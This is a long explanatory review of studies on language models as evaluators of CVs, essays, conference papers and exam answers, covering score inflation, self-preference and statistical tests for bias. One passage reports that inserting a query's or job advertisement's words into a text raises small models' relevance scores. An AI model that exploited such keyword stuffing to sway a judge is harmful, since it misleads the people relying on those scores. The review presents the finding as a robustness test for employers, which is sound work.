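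The study doesn't give a separate rate for deletions, and some of the funding changes were also deletions, so we can't conclude that models never detect missing content. When Roy and colleagues edited CVs, a model did lower its score for missing qualifications. This suggests that models can detect gaps when they have a list to check against, such as a job's requirements. A proposal that leaves out its sample size, by contrast, still reads smoothly. An employer who wants a model to detect gaps should therefore state in the prompt what a complete file contains.

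Reviewing the proposal section by section also helped, raising the detection score from 0.17 to 0.29. The whole proposal with its guidelines often exceeded 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A "council" of five reviewer roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, used far more computing but scored 0.17, no better than a single reading. The section-by-section reviewer also rated proposals about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. Some of its extra detections may therefore come from making more criticisms, although the checkers had instructions to ignore generic complaints.

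Nobody asked people to review the damaged versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 21.2%. Experienced reviewers also miss things, especially in long documents. Still, the experiment shows that if this model raises no complaints about a proposal, that is weak evidence that the proposal has no serious gaps.

### Traits inferred from indirect signals

A model can also infer what the file doesn't state. Hoffmann and colleagues could observe this because they had combined every value of every attribute in their freelancer profiles, so a profile's daily rate was unrelated to its years of experience. Each profile stated both. When the client offered €400 a day, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave lower scores to freelancers who asked for either more or less than that. In one explanation it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience".

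Inferring inexperience from a low rate has some basis, because inexperienced people probably charge less in a real market. But a freelancer may also ask for less because they need work quickly or want to attract their first clients. The profile already gave the years of experience, so the model was using a weak clue about something it could read directly. Depending on the size and direction of the gap, a rate mismatch lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points out of ten, about as much as a skills mismatch.

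Missing reputation lowered scores more. A freelancer with no record scored 1.2 points lower than one with five completed projects, top ratings and a platform badge. A single completed project reduced the gap to 0.56 points. Some gap is justified, because the best estimate for someone without a record is the average for newcomers, which is likely to be lower than the estimate for someone with excellent ratings. Whether 1.2 points is the right amount depends on how newcomers actually perform, which artificial profiles can't show.

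Gemini filled other gaps with more favorable assumptions. Freelancers who preferred part-time work lost almost nothing when the client wanted someone full-time, and Gemini's stated reason was that the schedule was negotiable. Freelancers who preferred remote work lost half a point when the client wanted someone on site, apparently because Gemini treated the location as fixed.

First names that suggested a woman or an Arabic man had almost no average effect on the score, but they slightly changed how the model treated weak evidence. A missing reputation lowered scores by 0.07 points more for profiles with Arabic men's names than for others, while too little experience lowered them by 0.07 points less. These tiny differences matter mainly because an audit that compares only average scores would miss them.

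### Resemblance to the model's own writing

In Robertson and Koyejo's experiment, real reviewers' reports lost most of their comparisons with model-written reviews. The reports may have been worse, or the judge may have favoured text like its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried to separate these explanations for job applications. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models became common, and removed the short summary at the top of each. Several models then wrote new summaries from the rest of each CV. A model then compared two summaries of the same person and chose the one it judged stronger.

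The evaluator had very little information to judge from. It saw only the two summaries, not the rest of the CV, and the median human-written summary had 50 words. Both summaries described the same candidate, so the wording or the choice of facts could explain a preference, but the candidate's ability could not.

Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a model chooses its own summary minus the share in which it chooses the other. After they adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and similar features, the value for the five largest models ranged from 67% to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest value, which means it chose its own summary over the human one about 91 times in 100. The smallest model showed no self-preference.

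Statistical adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people compare 30 pairs of summaries each without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even where the human annotators had preferred the human-written one. The sample is small, but it is the paper's best evidence that quality, as people judge it, doesn't fully explain the models' preference for their own summaries.

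The models saw the whole CV when they wrote their summaries, so they may have included useful facts that the applicant had left out. An evaluator who saw only the summaries could reasonably prefer the more informative one. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the models only polished the applicant's own summary and had to preserve the experience it described. The preference for the models' versions weakened but didn't disappear, which suggests that wording alone can produce it.

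"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name, because GPT-4o's results, at least, look more like a preference for model-written prose in general. In comparisons between its own summaries and DeepSeek-V3's, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often, even after statistical adjustment, while DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements of quality instead of the statistical adjustment, they found no significant self-preference between models. An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses may therefore still gain by using any common model.

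To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two CVs for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model evaluating them. The model then picked four of the ten CVs. Those with its own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Real pools don't contain the same person twice, and real candidates differ in ability, so wording would have less influence. The model should still favour its own summaries in real hiring, but the size of the effect may differ.

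Two remedies reduced the preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Combining each large model's vote with those of two very small models lowered it to between 23% and 30%. This second result doesn't show that the panel chooses better candidates, because adding random votes would also lower the preference. If two independent coin tosses replaced the small models, the majority would match the large model's choice three times in four, and a preference of 82% would fall to 41%. The tosses would weaken the influence of the candidates' actual merits just as much.

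A similar pattern may exist in exam grading. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam. A GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the remaining one 26. It gave the students' essays an average of 18.2. Of the 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks to 7 and the other to 2. This comparison doesn't show whether the GPT-based grader favoured GPT's writing, because GPT-4.1 may write better exam essays than most school-leavers.

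A trial at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows how hard it is to separate the causes in practice. According to The Irish Times' *The signs are AI prefers AI-written CVs* (2026), the firm received 178 applications for an IT job in its human resources department. Staff narrowed them down to about a dozen, which they and an AI agent on Microsoft's Copilot system then ranked separately. The rankings differed. The agent gave high scores to polished applications that claimed exceptional achievements in very little time. Staff found these applications too good to be true and suspected that AI had written them.

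The agent may have favoured AI-written text or taken improbable claims at face value. Katherine Rathbone, the firm's head of HR, offered a third explanation, that skill with AI was one of the criteria and the agent may have treated signs of AI use as evidence of that skill. The firm hired someone the agent had not ranked first. The trial can't show whose ranking was better, because there were only a dozen applications and there is no record of how the other applicants would have performed. However, the staff applied their knowledge of what someone with little experience can plausibly have done, and the agent apparently didn't apply such knowledge.

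### Why short essays can score well

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared human grades with scores from several GPT and Llama models that had no special training for the task. The models gave higher scores than people did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. Their higher scores for thin essays suggest that models don't reward polish and detail alone, because they would then mark such essays down more than people do.

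An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), suggests how this happens. It found that human raters often gave higher scores to longer essays and seemed to overlook spelling and grammar mistakes, while models took these mistakes into account. A short essay offers fewer opportunities for mistakes, so an evaluator that mainly deducts points for visible errors will score it leniently and mark down a writer who attempts more and makes occasional mistakes. This fits the planted-flaw experiment, in which the model responded much more to what was in the text than to what was missing from it.

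Shrinkage, which means moving an estimate toward the average when evidence is limited, can justify how the models judge the graduate's 200-word application, because the employer wants to know about the graduate and the application is only a small sample of what they can do. It doesn't apply to an essay grade, which measures the essay itself. The grader has the complete essay, so if the criteria reward a developed argument and the essay lacks one, there is no missing information to allow for.

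The human grades in these studies may also be unreliable, because people may judge quality by length and give credit for padding.

*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) tested four grading prompts for GPT-4 on 60 master's-level social science essays. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on how closely its grades matched human grades. The paper suggests that GPT-4 was grading general features of the essays, such as language and style, instead of applying the stated criteria. GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones follow instructions better, so an employer or school should test whether changing the criteria changes the scores in its own system.

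### Whether models report that a file is too thin

In most of these experiments, the model could not decline to judge. Sandström and Thelwall's prompt required a competence score even when the text contained no evidence of competence, and Xu and colleagues' simulation required exactly four finalists. A person with the same instructions might also have given a score without evidence.

Researchers have tested more directly whether models abstain, that is, withhold a definite answer when the information doesn't support one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. Some questions left out necessary details, some rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer. The models often answered anyway, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on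 average, even in mathematics and science, where such training otherwise helps.

In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, reasoning before answering brought models close to the correct probabilities, but training models to reason may also make them less likely to report that the evidence is insufficient. This trade-off is a possibility that still needs testing, because Filbry and colleagues used different models and tasks from Kirichenko and colleagues. The latter's results also date from mid-2025, and models have changed a great deal since.

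Models may detect that a question can't be answered from the information given and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. If that also holds for judgements about people, an employer might get better results by asking the model whether the evidence is sufficient before asking for a score.

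A thin file always allows a best estimate, however, whereas a question with a missing premise may have no answer. But Kelley's formula gives the same score of 42.5 to a typist with a completely uninformative page and to a well-documented average worker. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell that one is based on solid evidence and the other on none.

An evaluator therefore needs to report how much evidence it had as well as its estimate. Roy and colleagues' checklist format is one way to do this, because the model can mark a qualification as "unclear" instead of absent. The system could then defer a case to a person based on the number of unclear items as well as the score. An employer can test such a system before using it by removing the evidence for a qualification from some real CVs and counting how often the model marks that qualification as unclear.

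## Where models give higher scores than people

A model that has to guess missing information about a case could guess too high or too low. GPT-5-mini mostly guessed too high in the two studies where Rilke and Sliwka gave it no population figures. Neither study had human raters, so they don't show whether people would score the same cases lower. In other experiments, people often give lower scores than models do, but in some tasks the models give lower scores.

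### Chief executives and invented applicants

In the chief executive study, GPT-5-mini gave about 60% of the executives the middle rating on a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", and its ratings averaged 3.41. Nobody can say whether that is too high, because "Meets Expectations" has no agreed meaning. Rilke and Sliwka therefore asked the model which fifth of all S&P 500 chief executives each one belonged to, from 1 for the worst 20% to 5 for the best 20%. Correct ratings on this scale must average 3, because the fifths are equal in size. The model's ratings averaged 3.57, with one executive (0.2%) in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next.

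Good estimates from limited evidence cluster around the average, so they would rarely fall in the bottom fifth or reach a 5, and they would average about 3. The nearly empty bottom fifth therefore doesn't prove inflation on its own, but limited evidence can't explain why the model's ratings lie above the middle.

Managers' ratings of their own staff look similar to GPT-5-mini's. In the company records that Rilke and Sliwka compiled from earlier research, managers rarely used the lowest two of five levels, and the most common rating was the middle level or the one above it. But those employees did different jobs from those in the cases GPT-5-mini rated, so we can't tell from this whether the model is more lenient than a manager would be with the same case.

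Rilke and Sliwka used 540 applications for three entry-level jobs, each written to a preset level, so each rating can be checked. When the model read them one at a time and used the labelled scale, level-1 applications got about 2.3 on average, level-2 applications about 3.0 and level-4 applications about 4.4, according to a line fitted to the ratings. Most level-1 applications got a 2 or a 3, so a 3 would be an ordinary rating for the graduate's paragraph. Ratings were more accurate for strong applications, partly because the scale ends at 5, so a level-5 application can't be rated too high.

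GPT-5-mini also wrote the applications, so it may have favoured its own prose. Its "bottom 20%" applications may also be better than real ones at that level. The graduate's paragraph is a single run-on sentence, but it mentions a relevant degree and responds to the advertised job, which the weakest real applications may not do. If so, some of the scores of 2 and 3 were fair.

### Conference papers

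Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. They had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, two machine learning conferences that publish their reviews. The human scores averaged 5.70 out of 10 and the model's 6.86. The prompt already included two safeguards against inflation: an instruction to be critical and, for each possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers.

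The model overrated weak papers most. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 got 2.48 points more from the model, while those with an average of 7.5 got 0.34 points less. An evaluator that avoids both ends of the scale would produce this pattern, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies that found models do this. Regression to the mean, a statistical effect, can also produce the pattern and needs a separate test. Neither alone would raise the average over all papers by more than a point.

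In the study, the model gave at least a 3 to every paper that people rated 2.5 or lower on average. This is weaker evidence of generous scoring than it seems, because ICLR reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A paper with three 3s and a 1 averages 2.5, so a model that gave it a 3 would agree with most of its reviewers.

Of 500 rejected ICLR papers, 479 would have passed a cut-off of 5.0 on the model's scores. Zhu and colleagues chose that cut-off because at least 95% of the papers in the lowest accepted category had human scores above it. Such a cut-off keeps nearly all acceptable papers, so many rejected papers may have passed it on their human scores too. It is also based on human scores, and a model that scores a point higher needs a higher cut-off. But the model also gave some good papers low scores, which a higher cut-off wouldn't fix. Of the 91 papers that ICLR had placed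 in its top 5%, the model scored 29 below 6.5, while human reviewers had given nearly all of that group at least 6.5.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues describe a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected about 57%. A single disagreement between the model and the reviewers is therefore hard to interpret. But chance differences between reviewers mostly cancel out over 1,441 papers, so they can't explain the gap between the averages.

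The effect seems much smaller when a person remains responsible for the score. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of real ICLR reviews, which found that AI-assisted reviews scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same paper.

### A Polish law exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap. Three models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment from a set of facts, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose prompt included the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

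| Writer of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for language (of 10) | GPT-4o's score for language (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 3 | 8 |

Almost the entire gap comes from legal substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three drafts 0 out of 30, and GPT-4o gave all three 28. The committee found citations of nonexistent articles and of rulings that had little to do with the case. GPT-4o had the correct analysis to compare the drafts with, so a lack of information can't be the main reason it missed these faults. The drafts looked professional, and even the committee had the impression that they were legally sound until its members read them more closely.

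The study tested one older grader, GPT-4o, on three drafts written by models, so it can't show how GPT-4o would have marked human candidates or how a current model would have marked these drafts. It shows that a detailed marking scheme and a model answer don't guarantee strict marking.

### Passages that don't answer the question

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested a simpler judgement, whether a short passage answers a search query. Human assessors had labelled the passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave 45% to 67% of the passages a higher label than the assessors had, and gave only 5% to 12% a lower one. On average, the models' labels were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors'.

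Most of these errors were mild. The models rarely called an irrelevant passage perfectly relevant, but they often called it somewhat relevant. Part of the imbalance comes from the scale, because a passage with a human label of 0 can only be overrated. The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. When limited to answering "relevant" or "not relevant", every model assigned an average probability above 95% to both its right and its wrong answers.

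To find out what the models responded to, Yu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite passages without changing their meaning. All four models tended to give shortened passages lower labels. Lengthening raised the labels of passages that had scored low but sometimes lowered the labels of those that had scored high. These results are consistent with the finding that models overrate short essays, because that finding compares models with people, who may mark short essays down even more.

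Yu and colleagues then took passages that both people and models had labelled irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, by stating that these orange fish keep getting bigger. Most models then gave the passage a 1 or 2. Another version only listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together. Gemma 3 4B raised its labels about as much for this sentence as for the one that answered the question, while Qwen 3 8B mostly kept its labels at 0. The last version was the query itself. With it added, Gemma labelled most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Qwen and Mistral 7B were much less affected.

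If larger models share this weakness, an applicant could raise a score by repeating the words of the job advertisement. Qwen's results suggest that the weakness varies a good deal even among small models, so an employer would have to test the model it uses. It could add the advertisement's key terms to weak CVs, without adding any experience, and see whether the scores rise.

### Newer models and harsher scores

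Results from 2026 with stronger models are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, which native-speaking experts had also marked against lists of criteria. Four of the models scored the answers between 2.0 and 6.6 percentage points higher than the experts on average, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. Even GPT-5.4's marks were typically about 10 points away from the expert's, but its errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average.

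These gaps are far smaller than the one in the Polish exam, and some of them may come from how the experts marked. Only one expert marked each answer, and the Egyptian and Iraqi experts apparently differed in leniency. The researchers work for Perle AI, the company that supplied the experts.

In *PsychAgent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 rated the work of AI counselling systems and did not generally give higher scores than people. Its scores were on average 0.02 points below one human rater's and 0.04 below the other's. It scored TheraMind, one of the weaker systems, 0.17 points lower than the first rater did, whereas GPT-5-mini scored weak conference papers higher than people did. Gemini and the human raters used the same criteria and had to base their scores on evidence from the sessions, which may have helped prevent inflated scores.

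Models can also score essays lower than people do, as they did in earlier research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

The gap between models' scores and people's also depends on who wrote the text. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a model rated feedback written either by teaching assistants or by a model. Compared with people, the model scored the assistants' feedback lower and the model-written feedback higher. A preference for model-written text may therefore explain part of the inflation in the Polish exam and in Rilke and Sliwka's applications. It can't explain the inflation in the conference reviews, because authors submitted those papers in 2022, before language models were in common use.

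Models may mark by deduction, taking points off for each flaw they find. This could explain why they overrate short essays, and it would account for many of these differences. An evaluator that marks this way scores too high when it misses serious flaws and too low when it counts trivial ones. GPT-4o missed the legal errors in the Polish drafts, whereas spelling mistakes in an essay are easy to spot. The Arabic marking lists consisted largely of deductions, so a judge that overlooked an error gave too high a score.

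The conference reviews also fit this explanation. Unclear presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses that people listed but only 5% of those the model listed. The model's scores were also further above the human ones in fields such as theory, where a reviewer may have to check a proof. However, none of these studies tested the explanation directly. A good test would be to plant hidden and obvious flaws in the same texts and compare how many points people and models deduct for each.

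### Explanations from training

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn leniency from their training text. People write mostly favourably in performance reviews and articles about business leaders, so a model without a clear standard would default to favourable ratings. The similarity between GPT-5-mini's ratings and those in company records supports this explanation, as does how rarely the model gave an executive a 1 in any version of the task.

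This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't vary or measure the training text. The same model, with the same training, showed little leniency towards typists when the prompt gave it numbers and an average. So favourable training text can affect ratings only under some conditions, probably when the prompt doesn't specify a standard. Researchers could look for stronger evidence by checking whether executives with hostile press coverage get low ratings or just less generous ones.

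The high scores may also come from the training that makes models helpful. Developers adjust models according to which answers people prefer, and people may prefer agreeable ones. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier findings that models respond too positively to users. But in their experiment, the user was a reviewer who had asked for criticism, and the reviewed paper's author wasn't part of the exchange, so a model trying only to satisfy its user should have been strict. This training could explain the high scores only if it made models positive about whatever they read.

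Zhu and colleagues also scored the same ICLR papers with different prompts to test how much the instructions matter. The averages in the last row are calculated from their percentages.

| Model's score | No reference papers | With reference papers | Told to act as the most critical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
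| Average | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Telling the model to be strict and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed lowered its average score to about the human level, but it then gave nearly three quarters of the papers a 6. An employer who adds "be strict" to a prompt might likewise get a plausible average but scores that hardly distinguish one applicant from another. The experiment also shows that the level of a model's scores can depend heavily on the prompt, so a high average doesn't necessarily reflect a fixed tendency from training.

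### Vague labels, missing base rates and single cases

The remaining explanations concern how an employer sets up the task, and experimenters can test them by changing the setup. Rilke and Sliwka varied the scale and the number of cases in each prompt. For the applications, the table shows the fitted rating at level 3.

| Cases and scale | One per prompt | Three per prompt | Five per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
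| Executives, labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Executives, fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Level-3 applications, labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Level-3 applications, fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Replacing vague labels such as "Exceeds Expectations" with fifths did not bring ratings close to 3 when the model saw one case at a time, which suggests that the labels were not the main cause of high ratings. The executives' average rose, and the applications' rating barely changed. Fifths did make the model spread its ratings more widely, but across all group sizes they had almost no effect on how close the applications' ratings came to the preset levels.

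A missing base rate is a better explanation, because the model used the fifths well in the typing task, where the prompt supplied a base rate. That task was also numerical, which may be part of why the model did well. Zhu and colleagues' reference papers provide a separate test with written material. Giving the model these examples of each score lowered its average by half a point, but its scores were still well above the human ones.

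Rating several applications together also gives the model a rough base rate. With five applications in a prompt instead of one, ratings fell by 0.27 points on the labelled scale and by 0.49 on the scale of fifths. With fifths, the model put roughly 20% of the applications in each category, as it should. The average distance between the rating and the preset level fell from 0.75 to 0.51 points with labels and from 0.68 to 0.53 with fifths. Groups of three helped much less, and with fifths they didn't improve accuracy.

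Joint evaluation had the opposite effect on the executives' average rating, which rose by 0.21 points with labels and by 0.11 with fifths when the model saw five at a time. The model still put only 0.8% of the executives in the bottom fifth. Rilke and Sliwka argue that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger. It spread out the executives' ratings, mostly upwards, because they had clustered in the middle, and it lowered the applications' ratings, which had been too high.

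Joint evaluation didn't correct the executives' scores, since their average on the scale of fifths moved further from 3. Another possible explanation is that the prompts about applicants contained more evidence than the prompts about executives. When a model sees five applications together, it can compare their contents, and a weak one stands out next to a strong one. A list of five executives' names adds no facts about any of them, so the model can only compare what it learned about them in training. If this is right, joint evaluation should help employers when the evidence in the files differs between applicants, but do little when the files are nearly empty. Rilke and Sliwka's data can't confirm this explanation, because the two studies also differed in many other ways.

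Comparisons can also give inconsistent answers. Yu and colleagues showed their small models pairs of passages that differed in relevance and asked them to choose the more relevant one, once in each order. The models changed their choice in 24% to 45% of the pairs when the order was reversed. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. Asking twice, once in each order, is therefore a useful check on whether a preference is stable.

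Joint evaluation can disadvantage individual applicants because their scores can depend on who else is in the prompt. A decent application might get a 2 beside four excellent ones and a 4 beside four poor ones. Rilke and Sliwka drew their groups at random, so the effect does not favour any type of applicant on average. An employer could also score each application in several random groups and take the mean.

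### Correcting the scores afterwards

An employer can also keep the prompt unchanged and adjust the scores using cases that people have marked. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* on 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, using 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At least one model was much too harsh. In the worst case, the share of false fails (essays that passed on the human score but failed on the model's) was 56%. Calibration against human-scored essays reduced it to 10%, and 30 to 100 such essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. Averaging scores from several runs of the same model made them more stable but not more accurate.

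The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and there is no record of who gave them. Calibration makes a model match these scores on average, including any leniency in them. After calibration, each model still disagreed with people about particular essays.

A single deduction from every score works only if the inflation is about the same for all cases. In Rilke and Sliwka's study, the weakest applications got about 1.3 points too many and the second-strongest group about 0.4, so a deduction that suits the first group would be too large for the second. The problem is more extreme in the Polish exam, where GPT-4o's marks were on average 63 points too high. Subtracting 63 from each would leave GPT-4.1 with 25, Claude with 27 and Bielik with 22, so all three would correctly fail. But the committee had given them 37, 30 and 8, and a fixed deduction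 cannot reproduce those differences because GPT-4o gave all three similar marks.

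## Testing whether scores are inflated

Before lowering a model's scores to correct for inflation, an employer needs to know how large the inflation is and whether it is larger for weak applicants than for strong ones. The average inflation is fairly easy to measure. Comparing weak and strong applicants is harder, and one common method finds inflation in weak applicants' scores even when there is none.

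### Comparing both scores for each case

Suppose an employer's recruiters and a model score the same 100 applications from 1 to 5, with the same files and instructions. All figures for this employer are invented. For each application, the employer subtracts the recruiter's score from the model's. The 100 differences have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation $s$ of 1.0. The standard error, which measures how much this average would vary between samples of applications, is

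$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, so here it runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Because the interval excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which applications arrived. The model's scores are inflated if the recruiters' scores are taken as the standard.

Taking the difference between the model's and the recruiters' scores for each application removes the differences between applicants. If the model and the recruiters had scored separate random sets of 100 applications, and scores within each set had a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 0.17 instead of 0.1.

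Comparing scores between groups that weren't randomly assigned can mislead badly. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used word frequencies to detect which conference papers and reviews people had written with AI help. When they compared scores across ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025, adjusting for research area, AI-assisted reviewers seemed to be 0.38 points more generous to AI-assisted papers than to others. They then took the 10,945 papers that had both an AI-assisted and an ordinary review, and subtracted one score from the other for each paper. The extra generosity fell to 0.10 points, too little to rule out chance (p = 0.058).

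An average of differences treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong on a scale with labels such as "Meets Expectations". The sign test avoids this problem by counting only the direction of each difference. Suppose the model's score is higher for 42 applications, lower for 18 and the same for 40. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 among the 60 unequal pairs would occur about three times in a thousand. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account which differences are larger.

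*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) used the Wilcoxon test on five open models' scores for three collections of student essays. On average, the models gave lower scores than people did for every collection and with both prompts. A test for inflation should therefore check whether models score lower than people as well as higher.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more flexible method, ordered logistic regression. It treats each score as a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cut-off points divide into 1, 2, 3 and so on. It estimates the distances between the cut-off points from the data, so the steps between scores can differ in size. It also estimates how far the language model's scores lie above or below people's on the hidden scale.

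The standard error is too small if the employer counts related scores as separate evidence. Suppose the recruiters and the model score each of the 100 applications on five criteria, giving 500 differences. A model that is too generous on one criterion will often be too generous on the others in the same application. If the differences within an application have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is about 0.08, but treating all 500 as independent gives 0.045. The employer can avoid this by averaging the five differences for each application before calculating the standard error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* instead resampled whole submissions 10,000 times, keeping each submission's scores together, and recalculated the result each time. Repeated runs of the model on the same application don't count as separate evidence either.

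The same applies to recruiters. If four recruiters share the work and their leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the choice of recruiters adds a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$, which more applications won't reduce. The employer can then conclude that the model is more generous than these four recruiters, but not that it is more generous than recruiters in general. Dubois and colleagues handle this by estimating each evaluator's leniency together with the averages for people and for models.

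### What the average difference hides

In the invented example, the model's scores are 0.4 points too high on average, but the difference varies between applications. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, here between 1.6 points too low and 2.4 points too high. Bland and Altman (1986) introduced these boundaries as "limits of agreement" in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They compared readings from 17 people on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was only 2 litres per minute. But by the limits of agreement, one meter could read 80 litres per minute below the other or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use.

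Language models' scores can show the same pattern. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared a model's judgements of search results with people's. The model's scores were only about 0.28 points higher on average, but the limits of agreement ran from 1.6 points below the human score to 2.1 points above it.

The size of the difference may also depend on what the evaluators are judging. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and a model rated 20 pieces of code that software had reconstructed from finished programs, each before and after a language model tidied it. Both preferred the tidied version of at least 18 pieces. However, the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the model's ratings as in the person's, almost entirely because the two raters disagreed about the untidied code. The paper notes that this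 doesn't show whose ratings were wrong.

Bland and Altman recommend looking for such patterns in a plot with one point for each case. The horizontal axis shows the average of the two evaluators' scores, and the vertical axis shows the difference between them. If the model adds about 0.4 points to every application's score, the points scatter around a horizontal line at 0.4. If the model's scores cluster near the middle, the points slope downwards, because weak applications score too high and strong ones too low.

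### Shift and compression

An employer can also fit a straight line that predicts the model's score from the reference score:

$$\text{model score} = a + b \times \text{reference score}.$$

If the model's scores always match the reference scores, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. A model that scores every case half a point above the reference has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1, which is a pure shift. A slope below 1 means compression, because two cases one point apart on the reference are less than one point apart in the model's scores.

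The intercept is easy to misread as inflation when the slope isn't 1. GPT-5-mini's ratings of Rilke and Sliwka's applications, which had preset levels from 1 to 5, roughly follow the line 1.6 + 0.7 × level. The 1.6 is the predicted rating at level 0, which doesn't exist, so it isn't the number of points the model added. Measured from the middle of the scale, the same line is 3.7 + 0.7 × (level − 3). An application at level 3 therefore gets about 0.7 points too many, and each additional level raises the rating by only about 0.7 points.

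A slope below 1 can be correct, because ratings that follow Kelley's formula also have one. To check whether a model has compressed its scores too much, the employer can average the reference scores of all the cases the model scored 4. If the model shrinks its scores by the right amount, the average will be about 4. If it merely avoids the ends of the scale, the cases it scores 4 will average above 4, and those it scores 2 will average below 2.

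### Why weak cases can look inflated when they aren't

Researchers often group cases by their human scores and then compare the model's scores with those same human scores within each group. This makes an unbiased model appear to overrate weak cases and underrate strong ones.

To see why, take some invented figures for conference papers. The papers' true quality has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average score from each paper's human reviewers equals its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The reliability of the human average is then $1.5^2 / (1.5^2 + 1^2) = 0.69$. Suppose a paper has a human average of 2.5. It could be a 1.5 with generous reviewers or a 3.5 with harsh ones, but papers of quality 3.5 are more common because they are closer to the mean. The expected quality follows from Kelley's formula:

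$$5 + 0.69 \times (2.5 - 5) = 3.27.$$

A model that scores every paper correctly on average will therefore give this group a mean score of 3.27 and appear to inflate their scores by 0.77 points.

| Human average | Expected true quality | Apparent error of an unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.27 | +0.77 |
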